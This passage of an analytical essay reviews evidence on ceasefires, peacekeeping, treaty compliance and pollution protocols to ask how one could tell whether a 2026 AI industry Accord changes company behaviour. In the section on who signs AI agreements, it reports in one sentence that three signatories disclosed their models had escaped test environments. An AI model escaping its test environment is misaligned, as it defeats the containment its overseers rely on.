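| Class | What the agreement contains | Ended within three months, if one battle death counts as the end | Hazard compared with a cessation of hostilities | The same, if only violence counts as an ending |
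|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessation of hostilities | A promise to stop fighting | Almost 70% | (reference) | (reference) |
| Preliminary ceasefire | Compliance mechanisms as well | About 50% | 52% lower | 50% lower |
| Definitive ceasefire | Demobilization and terms on the disputed issue | About 30% | 71% lower | 57% lower |

These are large differences. If 28% of cessations of hostilities lasted a year, as in the earlier example, then with hazards this much lower, about 55% of preliminary ceasefires and 69% of definitive ones would last a year.

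The last column is there because a ceasefire that is replaced by a new one has not failed. Of the 147 ceasefires that ended, 74 ended because the parties signed a new one, often stronger. When Clayton and Sticher counted only the 73 that ended in violence, both more elaborate classes still did better than a simple promise, but the difference between preliminary and definitive ceasefires was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this count is unfair to definitive ceasefires, because a successful preliminary ceasefire almost always gives way to a definitive one and so drops out of the data before it can fail.

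The ranking held in most of their other checks, including when they added local and unilateral ceasefires, when they dropped ceasefires meant to be short from the start, and when they followed every ceasefire for no more than a year. If the same conflict had already had a cessation of hostilities, the next ceasefire's hazard of failing was about 64% higher, perhaps because some conflicts are harder to stop.

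Whether the agreement's text causes the difference is much less clear. Parties that can agree on how to disarm and how to settle their dispute are probably close to the end of their war, and might have stopped fighting under a much vaguer agreement. Clayton and Sticher controlled for the previous month's violence, the country's population and wealth, and the number of armed groups, among other things, but they couldn't control for how far the negotiations had got. They attribute the longer pauses both to the provisions and to the stage of bargaining that led the parties to adopt them.

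The same caution applies to AI agreements. On paper, the Accord is closest to a preliminary ceasefire, since it sets up internal controls, auditors and board committees but doesn't change the competition between the companies. If it lasts, that may be because the auditors were effective, or because the six companies willing to accept auditors already had the least intention of dropping them.

### Local truces in Syria

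Syria had far more ceasefires than most countries at war, with very mixed results. Williams and colleagues count more than 130. Many covered a single town or district. They cite earlier research by Karakus and Svensson, which found that many ceasefires in Syria had no effect or seemed to be followed by more violence.

*Local Ceasefires and De-escalation* (Lundgren, Svensson and Karakus, 2023) studied 145 local ceasefires from 2011 to 2019, using data on where each act of violence happened. One of its methods was interrupted time-series analysis, which estimates the trend in violence before a truce and checks whether the level or the trend changed when the truce began. If violence had been falling by 5% a month for half a year and kept falling at that rate after the truce, this method would attribute none of the decline to the truce, while a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute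 all of it.

The researchers expected local truces to work when the terms allowed trust to build gradually. According to Yamada's account of the results, violence was more likely to decline when the agreement set out steps to take in sequence. For example, the two sides might first exchange prisoners, then open a road, and then pull back their heavy weapons. Neither side loses much if the other cheats on one step, and each step that goes well makes it easier to risk the next.

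This evidence calls for caution because opponents who can agree on a sequence of steps may already trust each other more than those who can't, so the steps may partly be a sign of trust. A time-series comparison also can't rule out the effects of other events in the same week, such as the arrival of reinforcements or the departure of one group's fighters. Some local truces were close to surrenders, as Sosnowski's work on coercive ceasefires describes, and the violence there may have stopped because one side had won.

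Even so, the Syrian method is a better model for AI agreements than the big cross-country studies, because researchers can use it to study a single place with a long enough record. An evaluator could study one company the same way, given a few years of consistently measured incidents from before it signed.

### Gaza since October 2025

The ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect on 10 October 2025 as the first phase of President Trump's 20-point plan. In that phase, Hamas released its living Israeli hostages in exchange for Palestinian prisoners. ACLED, an independent organization that records violent events in conflicts around the world, reported in its *Middle East Overview* (2025) that violence involving Israeli forces fell nearly 48% from September to October, to its lowest level since February 2025. The immediate drop was probably larger, because the first nine days of October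 came before the ceasefire.

The decline was not steady. In mid-January, ACLED judged that the ceasefire had largely held and had halted the intense fighting, though Israeli forces were still carrying out attacks. But January had the most Israeli attacks of any month since the truce began. According to ACLED, at least 160 Palestinians died that month, twice as many as in December. In April 2026, violent events rose 35% from March and reported deaths passed 140 (Khdour 2026, ACLED).

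The size of the effect depends on whether we count events or deaths. Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*, from the Turkish state news agency, gives figures from Gaza's Health Ministry, which belongs to the administration of one of the parties. By 26 November 2026 the ministry had counted 74,772 Palestinian deaths since October 2023, including 1,705 from Israeli attacks since the ceasefire. Leaving out 851 bodies recovered during the truce, that is nearly 100 deaths a day before the ceasefire and about 4 a day since, a drop of about 96%. ACLED's first monthly count showed events falling by only about half.

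Each party also keeps its own list of violations. The Israeli military had reported 46 by Palestinian groups by 26 November 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Terrorist uses aid route to fire at Israeli troops* (2025). A year later the government in Gaza put Israel's violations at 6,405, according to Anadolu's *İsrail'in Gazze'de ateşkesi 6 bin 405 kez ihlal ettiği, 1690 Filistinliyi öldürdüğü*. The government also said that Israel had met only 33% of its obligations on aid trucks and 37% of those on border crossings. The lists cover different periods, and each party counts only the other side's violations, so neither list is a useful measure of how the truce is going.

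Whether the Gaza ceasefire has lasted depends on how its end is defined. If one battle death ends a ceasefire, this one ended no later than 22 November 2025, when Israeli troops killed a gunman who had opened fire on them from an aid route. If a ceasefire ends when the parties stop treating it as in force, it was still standing more than a year later. A dataset with a low death threshold would record Gaza as a quick failure, although the death rate after the supposed failure was a small fraction of what it had been.

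The truce is also a possible test of Werner and Yuen's argument, because an outside power designed the plan. They would expect trouble if American interest fades. A single case can't confirm their argument, and nobody can observe how the war would have gone without the plan. Even so, deaths fell so far and so suddenly that the truce very probably caused much of the drop. It is harder to tell how much the terms explain why some months are quieter than others.

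### Which features go with longer ceasefires?

Charap and colleagues reviewed the research on ceasefires after wars between states and listed features that tend to accompany a lasting peace. Fortna was one of the report's reviewers. The evidence for these features varies a lot, and some of it changes when civil wars are also considered.

**Monitoring.** Charap and colleagues found that peace lasted longer where a third party monitored the ceasefire. According to the CSIS analysis, monitors reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes. In civil wars, the pattern depends on the type of ceasefire. Clayton and Sticher's figures imply that non-definitive ceasefires had about a 56% lower hazard of collapse if the text provided for monitoring, while definitive ceasefires had about an 80% higher hazard. Monitoring is unlikely to have caused the higher hazard. Sticher suggests that parties who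 expect trouble write monitoring into the ceasefire itself, while parties in easier cases leave it to a general committee under the peace agreement. The link between monitoring and longer-lasting ceasefires is therefore fairly well supported for non-definitive ceasefires, but similar selection could make monitoring look more or less effective there than it is.

Monitors also need some power to act on what they see. The Minsk agreements were meant to end the 2014–2021 phase of the war in eastern Ukraine. Charap and colleagues blame the agreements' failure partly on the international monitors' lack of a mandate to say who was responsible for a violation. Nobody had the job of imposing penalties either.

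**Separation of forces.** Fortna found that demilitarized zones were associated with longer peace even after she controlled for the circumstances of the war, and Charap and colleagues recommend them. The benefit is plausible because soldiers several kilometers apart have fewer accidental clashes and need more time to launch a surprise attack. Pulling troops back helps most when a side gives up land it held before the war, which governments rarely agree to. The evidence comes mostly from wars between states with a clear front line, so it may not apply to a civil war in which the two sides live in the same towns. AI has no close equivalent, although an agreed waiting period before each release would give competitors similar warning.

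**Dispute commissions.** Joint commissions, in which officers from both sides investigate incidents together, are among the provisions Fortna links to longer-lasting ceasefires, and Charap and colleagues think they are the most useful way to resolve disputes. But Russian and Ukrainian officers sat on a similar commission from 2015 to 2017 and the fighting continued, perhaps because the Minsk agreements had no mechanism for deciding who was at fault. The evidence is moderately strong for commissions in general and weak for any particular design. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly about standards, but the published accounts of its terms do not mention anyone to hear one company's complaint about another.

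**Clear terms.** The evidence that clear terms help ceasefires last is thin, and Charap and colleagues say only that specific agreements "may be more successfully implemented" than vague ones. Their best example is again Minsk, where the text was unclear about the withdrawal of heavy weapons and gave no precise coordinates for the security zone, so each side could read it in its own favor. But Minsk had many other problems, including rushed negotiations and a failure to address what the war was about, so we can't tell from it how much the vagueness mattered. Parties who agree on the substance also find it easier to write precise terms, so precision may partly be a sign that they were going to comply anyway.

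Fortna and the RAND review both link peacekeeping with longer peace after wars between states. But in Clayton and Sticher's main model of civil-war ceasefires, peacekeeping made almost no difference to the risk of a ceasefire failing (a coefficient of 0.04, far from statistically significant). This result is hard to interpret without knowing whether peacekeepers go to the easy cases or the hard ones.

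## Do agreements change the parties that sign, or only attract those already willing?

Peacekeepers mostly go to countries where war is more likely to return, so simply comparing countries with and without them makes them look less effective than they are. Suppose they go only to countries where a civil war has a 60% chance of starting again, and they cut that chance to 40%. In the countries they stay out of, the chance is 30%. War then returns in 40% of the countries with peacekeepers and 30% of those without, so the peacekeepers look harmful even though they prevented 20 wars in every 100 countries they went to.

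A selection effect is a misleading comparison that arises because the parties that joined an arrangement already differed from those that did not. It can make an agreement look more effective than it was. Suppose that none of ten AI companies has an outside auditor, but four have already decided to hire one. Those four and one other company then sign an agreement that requires auditors. All five signatories hire auditors, and the other five companies don't. Compliance is 100%, but the agreement changed the behavior of only one signatory.

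The same sum describes both cases:

observed gap = effect on those that joined + gap that would have existed anyway

The gap in auditor use between signatories and other companies is 100 percentage points. Of these, 80 would have existed without the agreement, because 80% of the signatories would have hired an auditor anyway and none of the other companies would. The agreement's effect is the remaining 20. For the peacekeepers, the gap of 10 points combines an effect of −20 with a difference of 30 that would have existed without them. An evaluator can observe only the total gap. Comparing each company with its own past would not help, since none of the ten had an auditor before the agreement. The four willing companies differed from the rest only in their plans, which outsiders could not see.

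Political scientists say an agreement screens when it attracts parties already willing to comply, and constrains when it changes what parties do. The auditor agreement screened in four companies and constrained one.

### Where peacekeepers go

Real peacekeeping resembles the invented example, though the contrast is weaker. Fortna's 2004 study *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* examined 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars fought since 1944, 41 of which had peacekeepers. Fighting between the same parties resumed in 39% of the cases with peacekeepers and 42% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For UN missions alone, the figures were 43% with peacekeepers and 40% without.

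Fortna then looked at which wars the peacekeepers had gone to. UN missions seldom followed a clear victory, after which peace tends to last because the loser is too weak to resume fighting. Peacekeepers also tended to stay out of countries with large armies. Other things equal, missions that needed the parties' consent were less likely after a formal peace treaty than after an informal truce, so peacekeepers weren't simply choosing wars whose parties had already committed to peace.

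One of these differences, whether one side won, changes the comparison in her list of 55 cases after the Cold War. War resumed in 11 of the 30 cases without UN peacekeepers (37%) and 9 of the 25 with them (36%). But 14 of the 30 had ended in victory for one side, compared with only 2 of the 25. Among the wars without a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 cases without peacekeepers (50%) and 8 of 23 with them (35%).

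Fortna used survival analysis to control for several differences at once, including the war's outcome, length and death toll, the country's level of development and the size of its army. After the Cold War, the risk of renewed fighting was almost 70% lower while peacekeepers were present. UN missions alone cut it by about half. When she also credited peacekeepers with peace that continued after they left, the overall reduction rose to 84%. For the whole period since 1947, the reduction while they were present was only about 30% and not statistically significant.

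The post-Cold War estimates rest on 51 cases, which is few for a model with eleven variables. The UN also almost never sent peacekeepers after a victory, so there are almost no cases to compare, and any estimate of what peacekeepers would have achieved there comes mainly from the model's assumptions.

Matching avoids some of this guesswork. The researcher pairs each case that had peacekeepers with one that did not but was similar before the peacekeepers arrived, and drops cases with no reasonable match. CARES Blog's *A Matching Guide* illustrates the method with a 2008 study of UN peacekeeping by Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti. They found that UN missions sent after a civil war helped peace last, but found no effect from missions sent during the war.

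This makes Fortna's result more convincing, because a different method with weaker assumptions supports the same conclusion. Later work has, if anything, strengthened the case. *Pay for Peace* (Craig 2007) reported Fortna's later estimate that UN peacekeepers since the Cold War cut the chance of renewed fighting within five years of a ceasefire by 50 to 80 percent. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna 2020) reviewed many studies and found a strong link between peacekeepers and peace despite known problems with the research, though Fortna helped create the field under review.

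Matching can only pair cases on what researchers have measured. If UN diplomats learn in private that two leaders are tired of war and send peacekeepers partly for that reason, the peacekeepers will get credit for the leaders' change of mind. Fortna's evidence suggests that peacekeepers mostly go where peace is harder to keep, but it can't rule out that they sometimes go where peace was already more likely.

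### High compliance with shallow agreements

Treaties raise the opposite worry, because states choose which ones to join and usually help to write them. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty promises. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change, rather than to deliberate cheating. They therefore thought that helping a state comply would generally work better than punishing it. Other scholars call this view the managerial school.

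Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was mostly high with little enforcement, but argued that this is often because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Where states did break their promises and selection was less of a problem, self-interest and enforcement both mattered.

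Their argument depends on depth, which is how far an agreement requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements are more tempting to break. A company that had already planned to hire an auditor gains little by breaking its promise to hire one, but a company that has promised to hold back a finished model for six months could gain a great deal by releasing it early. So even if every company kept its promise to hire an auditor, that would be no evidence that companies would keep a promise to delay a release, and a regulator who concluded from it that penalties were unnecessary could be badly wrong.

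Signatories can also comply with a deep agreement, so high compliance does not show that an agreement is shallow. The Chayeses also argue that negotiations can change what governments want. A government might arrive at the talks opposed to a rule, come to see its advantages, and sign an agreement it is now happy to follow. An evaluator who measured its willingness on the day of signing would conclude that the agreement had only attracted a government already willing to comply, although the talks had changed its behavior.

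### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

The most contested attempt to tell whether agreements change the countries that sign them or only attract those already willing concerns a rule in the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept the rule, Article VIII, promise not to restrict current payments abroad, so an importer, for example, can buy the foreign currency it needs to pay a supplier. A country can't formally withdraw its acceptance, and the IMF neither directly rewards countries for accepting nor punishes them for refusing.

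In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that governments accept Article VIII to reassure markets, because breaking a legal promise damages a government's reputation. Her data covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in about 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76%, a gap of 50 percentage points. After controlling for measured differences between countries, she estimated that signing made a country up to 27 points less likely to restrict payments.

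Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that much of the change came before countries signed. Over roughly the four years before signing, the share that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF contributes to this pattern because it generally encourages countries to lift their restrictions first and then urges them to sign. Even long before they signed, future signatories were less likely to restrict payments than countries that never signed.

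Von Stein suspected that something nobody had measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets, made countries both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. Her model therefore has three parts:

- A country signs if θ + wγ + μ > 0.
- A signatory restricts payments if α_S + xβ_S + ε_S > 0.
- A non-signatory restricts payments if α_N + xβ_N + ε_N > 0.

The variables w and x are measured conditions, such as economic growth, and γ and the βs are their weights. θ, α_S and α_N are the starting tendencies to sign or to restrict, and μ, ε_S and ε_N stand for everything unmeasured. If a belief in open markets raises μ and lowers ε_S, the two are negatively correlated, and an ordinary regression will attribute the belief's effect to the treaty. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 for signatories, which is strong evidence of hidden selection if the model is right.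 The estimate for non-signatories was −0.34, which could have been due to chance.

She then predicted an average non-signatory's behavior using both the non-signatories' equation and the signatories'. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 points in the first year after the country lifted them and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries. Signing takes enough effort to put off governments that don't intend to comply, so markets can still learn something useful about a country from its signature.

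In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection was a real problem but pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If governments suffer for breaking a promise, those that expect to break it won't sign, and those that do sign will try harder to keep it when circumstances change. They also argued that the treaty may have caused some of the fall in restrictions before signing, because governments may have lifted restrictions so that they could sign safely.

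Von Stein had considered whether governments liberalized in order to sign and thought it unlikely, partly because restrictions gradually increased again after countries signed. A government that cared about its reputation as a signatory would be unlikely to behave best just before it joined. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that some governments did liberalize in order to sign. Neither side had data on governments' motives.

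Simmons and Hopkins were more persuasive on the statistics. Von Stein's model included an indicator for the years after a country signed. Because it equals one only for signatories, it predicts signing almost perfectly, and the method can't produce valid estimates when that happens. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model with the hidden correlations fixed at zero, which assumes no hidden selection. For a country one year past its last restriction, signing lowered the chance of a new restriction by 16.4 percentage points. When they let the correlations vary, the effect was 12.9 points. Hidden selection explained only about 3.5 points of the difference between von Stein's result and Simmons's estimate of 27. Most of the rest came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

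Simmons and Hopkins then used matching to compare 66 countries that signed with similar countries. They looked at each of the 66 over six years, from four years before signing to the year after, and searched 1,634 similar periods in other countries for matches. Both countries in a pair had to have restricted payments in the same number of the first four years, and the matched groups had to be broadly alike on other measures. These included openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which they used as signs of a government's political will. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66.

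| Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of signatories and non-signatories | 50 points |
| Regression controlling for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| Selection model that allows for unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Matching with similar non-signatories | 17.7 points in the year of signing, 24.2 points in the year after |

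The matched estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the year after signing runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and the interval for the year of signing just includes zero. The matched signatories are also unrepresentative. In one matched set, 66% of them were still restricting payments the year before they signed, compared with 31% of all signatories in von Stein's figures. Countries that had already lifted their restrictions were probably left out because there were few similar non-signatories to match them with.

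This suggests that both sides may be partly right. Article VIII required little change from countries that had already liberalized but a lot from those that had not, and the matched estimate mostly concerns the second group. Some of the fall in the year of signing may still be due to the Fund, which generally did not let countries sign while they had restrictions. Matching would also miss cases where a finance minister had recently decided to liberalize and signed as part of the same plan.

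### Measuring willingness

Yonatan Lupu (2013) tried to measure states' willingness. Political scientists use voting records to place legislators on a scale, since members who often vote together probably want similar things. Lupu did the same with states, treating the decision to join a treaty or stay out of it much like a vote. He could then compare states that had joined the treaty he was studying with states that had similar preferences but had not joined.

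A state's record on many treaties is a better guide to its general attitude than a single proxy such as membership of the trade system, but it can miss reluctance about one subject. A government that joins almost every treaty may have no intention of giving up torture, and its record would make it look more willing to do so than it is.

Armed groups offer another test, but selection makes it harder to credit the agreement with changing them. Only states can join the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, so since 2000 an organization called Geneva Call has offered armed groups a similar pledge, with missions to verify compliance. Some groups had already changed before signing, including the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, which had stopped using mines by the time it signed in 2001. The FARC in Colombia never signed, yet it began removing mines in 2015 as part of the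 peace process.

Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, studied governments and armed groups in countries where Geneva Call was working, up to 2009. In a simple comparison, groups that had signed used mines about as often as groups that had not. When the researchers modeled signing and mine use together, signing was associated with a significantly lower chance of using mines. Unmeasured factors seemed to make some groups more likely both to sign and to use mines. This is plausible because Geneva Call concentrates on groups that have used mines, much as peacekeepers go where war is likely to return.

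In a simple comparison, governments in the Ottawa treaty used mines less than those outside it. Gleditsch and colleagues report that this effect disappears once they model the decision to sign, but the estimate only shrank from −0.65 to −0.55, while its margin of error nearly doubled. The data are too weak to show whether the treaty changed what governments did. The measure of mine use is also rough because it includes bombs set off by remote control. Of the 41 groups that had signed by 2009, 17 were in Somalia, but the main results mostly held when the researchers left Somalia out.

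### Who signs AI agreements

With AI agreements, selection starts when someone writes the terms. Zuckerberg drafted the 2026 Accord, for example, and a company that writes its own obligations has little reason to choose ones it would struggle to meet.

*The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017) found that global environmental agreements with a larger share of democracies among their members are less likely to have precise, binding terms and an outside body to apply them. The paper's explanation is that elected leaders suffer more politically at home for breaking a promise, so they prefer vaguer promises, which are harder to break. If companies think the same way, those under the closest public scrutiny may prefer the vaguest terms. That would help explain why an agreement can have many respected signatories and very little depth.

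The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are similar to the auditor example. Their main requirement was that companies publish a framework for handling the risks of frontier models. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind four days before the companies signed. At least three of the sixteen signatories had therefore largely met the main requirement before signing, so an evaluator should look for most of the effect among the other thirteen.

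Google DeepMind's timing raises the same question as that of the IMF countries that liberalized before they signed. The company may have planned its framework long before the summit, or hurried to finish it in time. The agreement may deserve some credit for the framework if the baseline is November 2023, when governments announced the summit in South Korea, but none if it is the day before the summit. The earlier baseline is safer for judging the whole process, but using it also requires accounting for everything else that happened in those six months.

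Refusals are informative too. In 2025, some companies declined to sign all or part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting about a thousand participants, including the AI companies. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, although Google complained that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

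The table shows which of four agreements each of seven frontier developers signed, a small version of the record that Lupu assembled for states.

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
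| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |

Meta accepted three agreements without legal force but refused the EU's Code of Practice, which is tied to a law. This suggests that the Code would have required more of Meta than the others did. The refusal is weaker evidence of Meta's views on safety, because its public objections were mostly legal. Still, Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

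Four agreements are far too few to rank companies by willingness. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have identical records, though their attitudes to safety may differ a good deal. Companies also had practical reasons to sign that were unrelated to willingness. The European Commission offered signatories of the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, while companies that didn't sign had to show in some other way that they met the Act. Because the Act applies to signatories and non-signatories, comparing them can show at most what the Code added to the law.

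Selection probably biases the evidence on the Accord in both directions. Its signatories may be more willing than other companies to accept outside checks, which would make the Accord look more effective than it is. But they also include developers of some of the most capable models, and three of them had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. Comparing their incidents in 2027 with those of companies that build weaker models could make the Accord look useless or even harmful, just as the raw figures did for UN peacekeepers. A fairer comparison would pair each signatory with a non-signatory whose models were about as capable and whose record before September 2026 was similar. Amazon and Microsoft are the obvious candidates, and there may be no others.

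## What have studies of treaties found, and how did they find it?

Most treaties that researchers have evaluated had no clear effect on the problems they address, according to the broadest review so far, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. But a study can find no clear effect either because the treaty did nothing or because the data and method could not have detected its effect. Research on sulphur pollution, nuclear weapons and human rights shows how hard it can be to tell which.

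### A review of 224 evaluations

Hoffman directs the Global Strategy Lab at York University in Toronto. His team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's impact in numbers, he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then pooled the estimates from the 82 studies they considered strongest. More than 250,000 treaties exist, so the 224 studies cover a tiny share, and researchers have probably paid most attention to the famous ones.

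The team sorted the treaties into six fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties tended to make progress toward their goals. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* lists the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade among the best performers and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases among the weaker ones. A few treaties seemed to do harm. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the review linked to a rise in child labour. I would not put much weight on that result, because every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so a study has to rely on differences in when countries joined.

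The team also compared treaties by their complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the lab gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement, and doubts that new treaties outside trade and finance are worth the effort without such measures. On this evidence the 2026 Accord looks weak, since it relies on oversight by auditors and board committees and has no penalties.

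One good reason not to apply the result so directly is that it depends on both the size of each treaty's effect and how precisely that effect was measured. To pool such different treaties, the team converted the results into Z-statistics, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. If a trade treaty raises trade by 5% with a standard error of 1%, its Z is 5. If a human rights treaty cuts torture by 20% with a standard error of 15%, its Z is only 1.3, though the effect is four times as large. Customs offices record trade every month, while torture is mostly hidden, so the effects of trade treaties are easier to measure precisely. Trade treaties could therefore come out ahead even if both kinds worked equally well.

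Some problems are also easier to solve than others. Mitchell argues in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that comparing treaties accurately requires close attention to the problems they address. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of research in one journal, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, where the parties want the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Some researchers class the hole in the ozone layer as benign for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. Salt in a shared river is malign, because the upstream country would pay for a clean-up that benefits the country downstream. In a trade treaty, each government gets the access it wants to the other's market and can take back its own concessions if the other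 cheats. Trade treaties might therefore succeed because of the kind of problem they address, whatever their terms.

The finding on enforcement is open to the same doubt as the link between monitoring clauses and longer ceasefires. Governments may accept penalties most readily where they already intend to comply, or insist on them where they expect cheating. Downs and colleagues would expect penalties to matter most in deep agreements, but a pooled average combines deep and shallow ones.

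The review is still not good news for treaties. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out the review's plan in advance, including the breakdowns by field, enforcement and study design, so Hoffman's team could not simply pick the comparisons that gave a striking answer. The review gives reason to be less confident that a treaty works because governments signed it. It is less useful for judging whether a particular agreement works, or what would have made it work.

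Hoffman reports that evaluations of treaties' longer-term legal effects found much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. He takes this to mean that treaties work by socializing governments and changing norms, not through their legal force. It could also mean that governments change their behavior before they ratify, in which case a study that measures change from ratification counts much of the treaty's effect as part of the baseline. For sulphur, the result depends on which date the study uses.

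### Sulphur: did emissions fall because of the protocols?

In the 1960s, scientists began to link sulphur dioxide from continental Europe to the acid lakes of Scandinavia. European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution in 1979 that set out general principles but no targets. The Helsinki protocol of 1985 then committed its members to cut sulphur emissions to at least 30% below their 1980 level by 1993. The Oslo protocol of 1994 gave each member its own emissions ceilings for 2000, 2005 and 2010.

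Emissions fell a great deal. But most countries had started cutting by the early 1980s, when the Helsinki talks were only beginning, and countries outside the protocols cut too. Difference-in-differences uses those outsiders to estimate what would have happened anyway. It is the calculation behind the earlier example of AI incidents, which fell from 100 to 60 among signatories and from 100 to 70 among other companies:

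effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

effect = (60 − 100) − (70 − 100) = −10

The two groups don't have to start at the same level. If the signatories have always polluted less because they have more hydroelectric dams, that difference is there both before and after the agreement, so the subtraction removes it. The method does need parallel trends, meaning that without the agreement, the signatories' emissions would have changed by as much as the non-signatories' did. Researchers can't check this for the years after the agreement, but they can check whether the two groups' emissions moved together beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, though something other than the agreement could still have pushed them apart later.

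Suppose emissions were already falling by 5% a year in the countries that joined the protocol, because they were switching from coal to gas, and by 2% a year elsewhere. If both trends continued, the difference-in-differences estimate of the protocol's effect would be a reduction of 3 percentage points a year, even though the protocol did nothing.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, studied the Helsinki protocol using data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, with particular attention to how countries choose whether to join. Countries that ratified it cut their emissions significantly, but Ringquist and Kostadinova could discern no effect of the protocol itself. Because the data start in 1980, they show only five years of each country's emissions trend before the protocol.

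Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used a much longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. Eighteen of them had ratified the Helsinki protocol, 19 the Oslo protocol and 6 neither. Their model of each year's change in emissions was, in simplified form:

change in log emissions = country's own growth rate + year effect + δ × (1 if the protocol applies, otherwise 0) + effect of changes in GDP and population

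The year effect captures whatever happened to every country in the same year, such as a rise in the price of oil. The country's own growth rate allows for countries whose emissions were already changing at different rates. δ is the estimated effect of the protocol on yearly growth in emissions, after accounting for both.

Without the year effects and the separate growth rates, the Helsinki protocol seemed to cut emissions by 6.2% a year and the Oslo protocol by 8.5%. Including them lowered the estimates to 3.1% and 4.0%. These are still large effects, since a cut of 3.1% a year leaves emissions about 22% lower after eight years. But the 95% interval for Helsinki runs from a cut of about 7% a year to an increase of about 1%, so the data are consistent with a large effect or none.

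Aakvik and Tjøtta also tested how far chance could explain such results. They invented 1,000 placebo protocols, assigned countries to them at random, and ran the same model on each. Because the placebos could have no effect, the spread of their estimates shows what the model produces by chance. They drew the placebos in four ways. In three, the estimates for both real protocols were significant at the 10% level. In the fourth, where a country stayed in its placebo protocol for the whole of the real protocol's period, they were not. I would trust the fourth most because it resembles the real protocols most closely. The paper concluded that the evidence did not settle the matter.

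In the published version, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) let each country follow its own curved path over time instead of a constant growth rate, and found no significant effect of either protocol.

Isaksen (2018) argues in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* that those separate paths were the problem. European emissions rose until the 1970s and then fell. A curve that rises and then falls fits that history quite well whatever caused the decline, so little of the decline is left to attribute to the protocol. When she reran Aakvik and Tjøtta's analysis, she found that the separate paths were the main reason they had found so little effect.

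Her own method compares each member with a weighted mix of non-members whose emissions had followed almost the same path before the agreement. Her data run from 1970 to 2008 and cover countries around the world, partly because non-members in Europe may have copied their neighbours' policies and technology, which would make them look too much like members. She left out Germany and the countries most affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union. Members' sulphur emissions were 23% lower than those of the comparison mix after five years and 22% lower after ten.

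But those years run from 1980, so the whole gap had opened by about the time the Helsinki protocol was signed. When Isaksen measured from 1987, the year the protocol came into force, the effect was small and not statistically significant. She defends the earlier date because the 1979 convention was mainly about sulphur, and because any country that expected a 1980 baseline had a reason to cut early. She also mentions the opposite explanation, that countries whose emissions were already falling were more willing to ratify. France, for example, was replacing oil and coal power stations with nuclear ones in the early 1980s, mainly because of the price of oil.

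I think the Helsinki protocol itself added little after 1985. The wider process that began in 1979 may have achieved a good deal, depending on how many of the early cuts governments made because of the talks, but we can't tell this from emissions data. The later Oslo protocol may have been shallow. Isaksen describes a simulation by Finus and Tjøtta in which its targets were very close to what each country would have chosen in its own interest.

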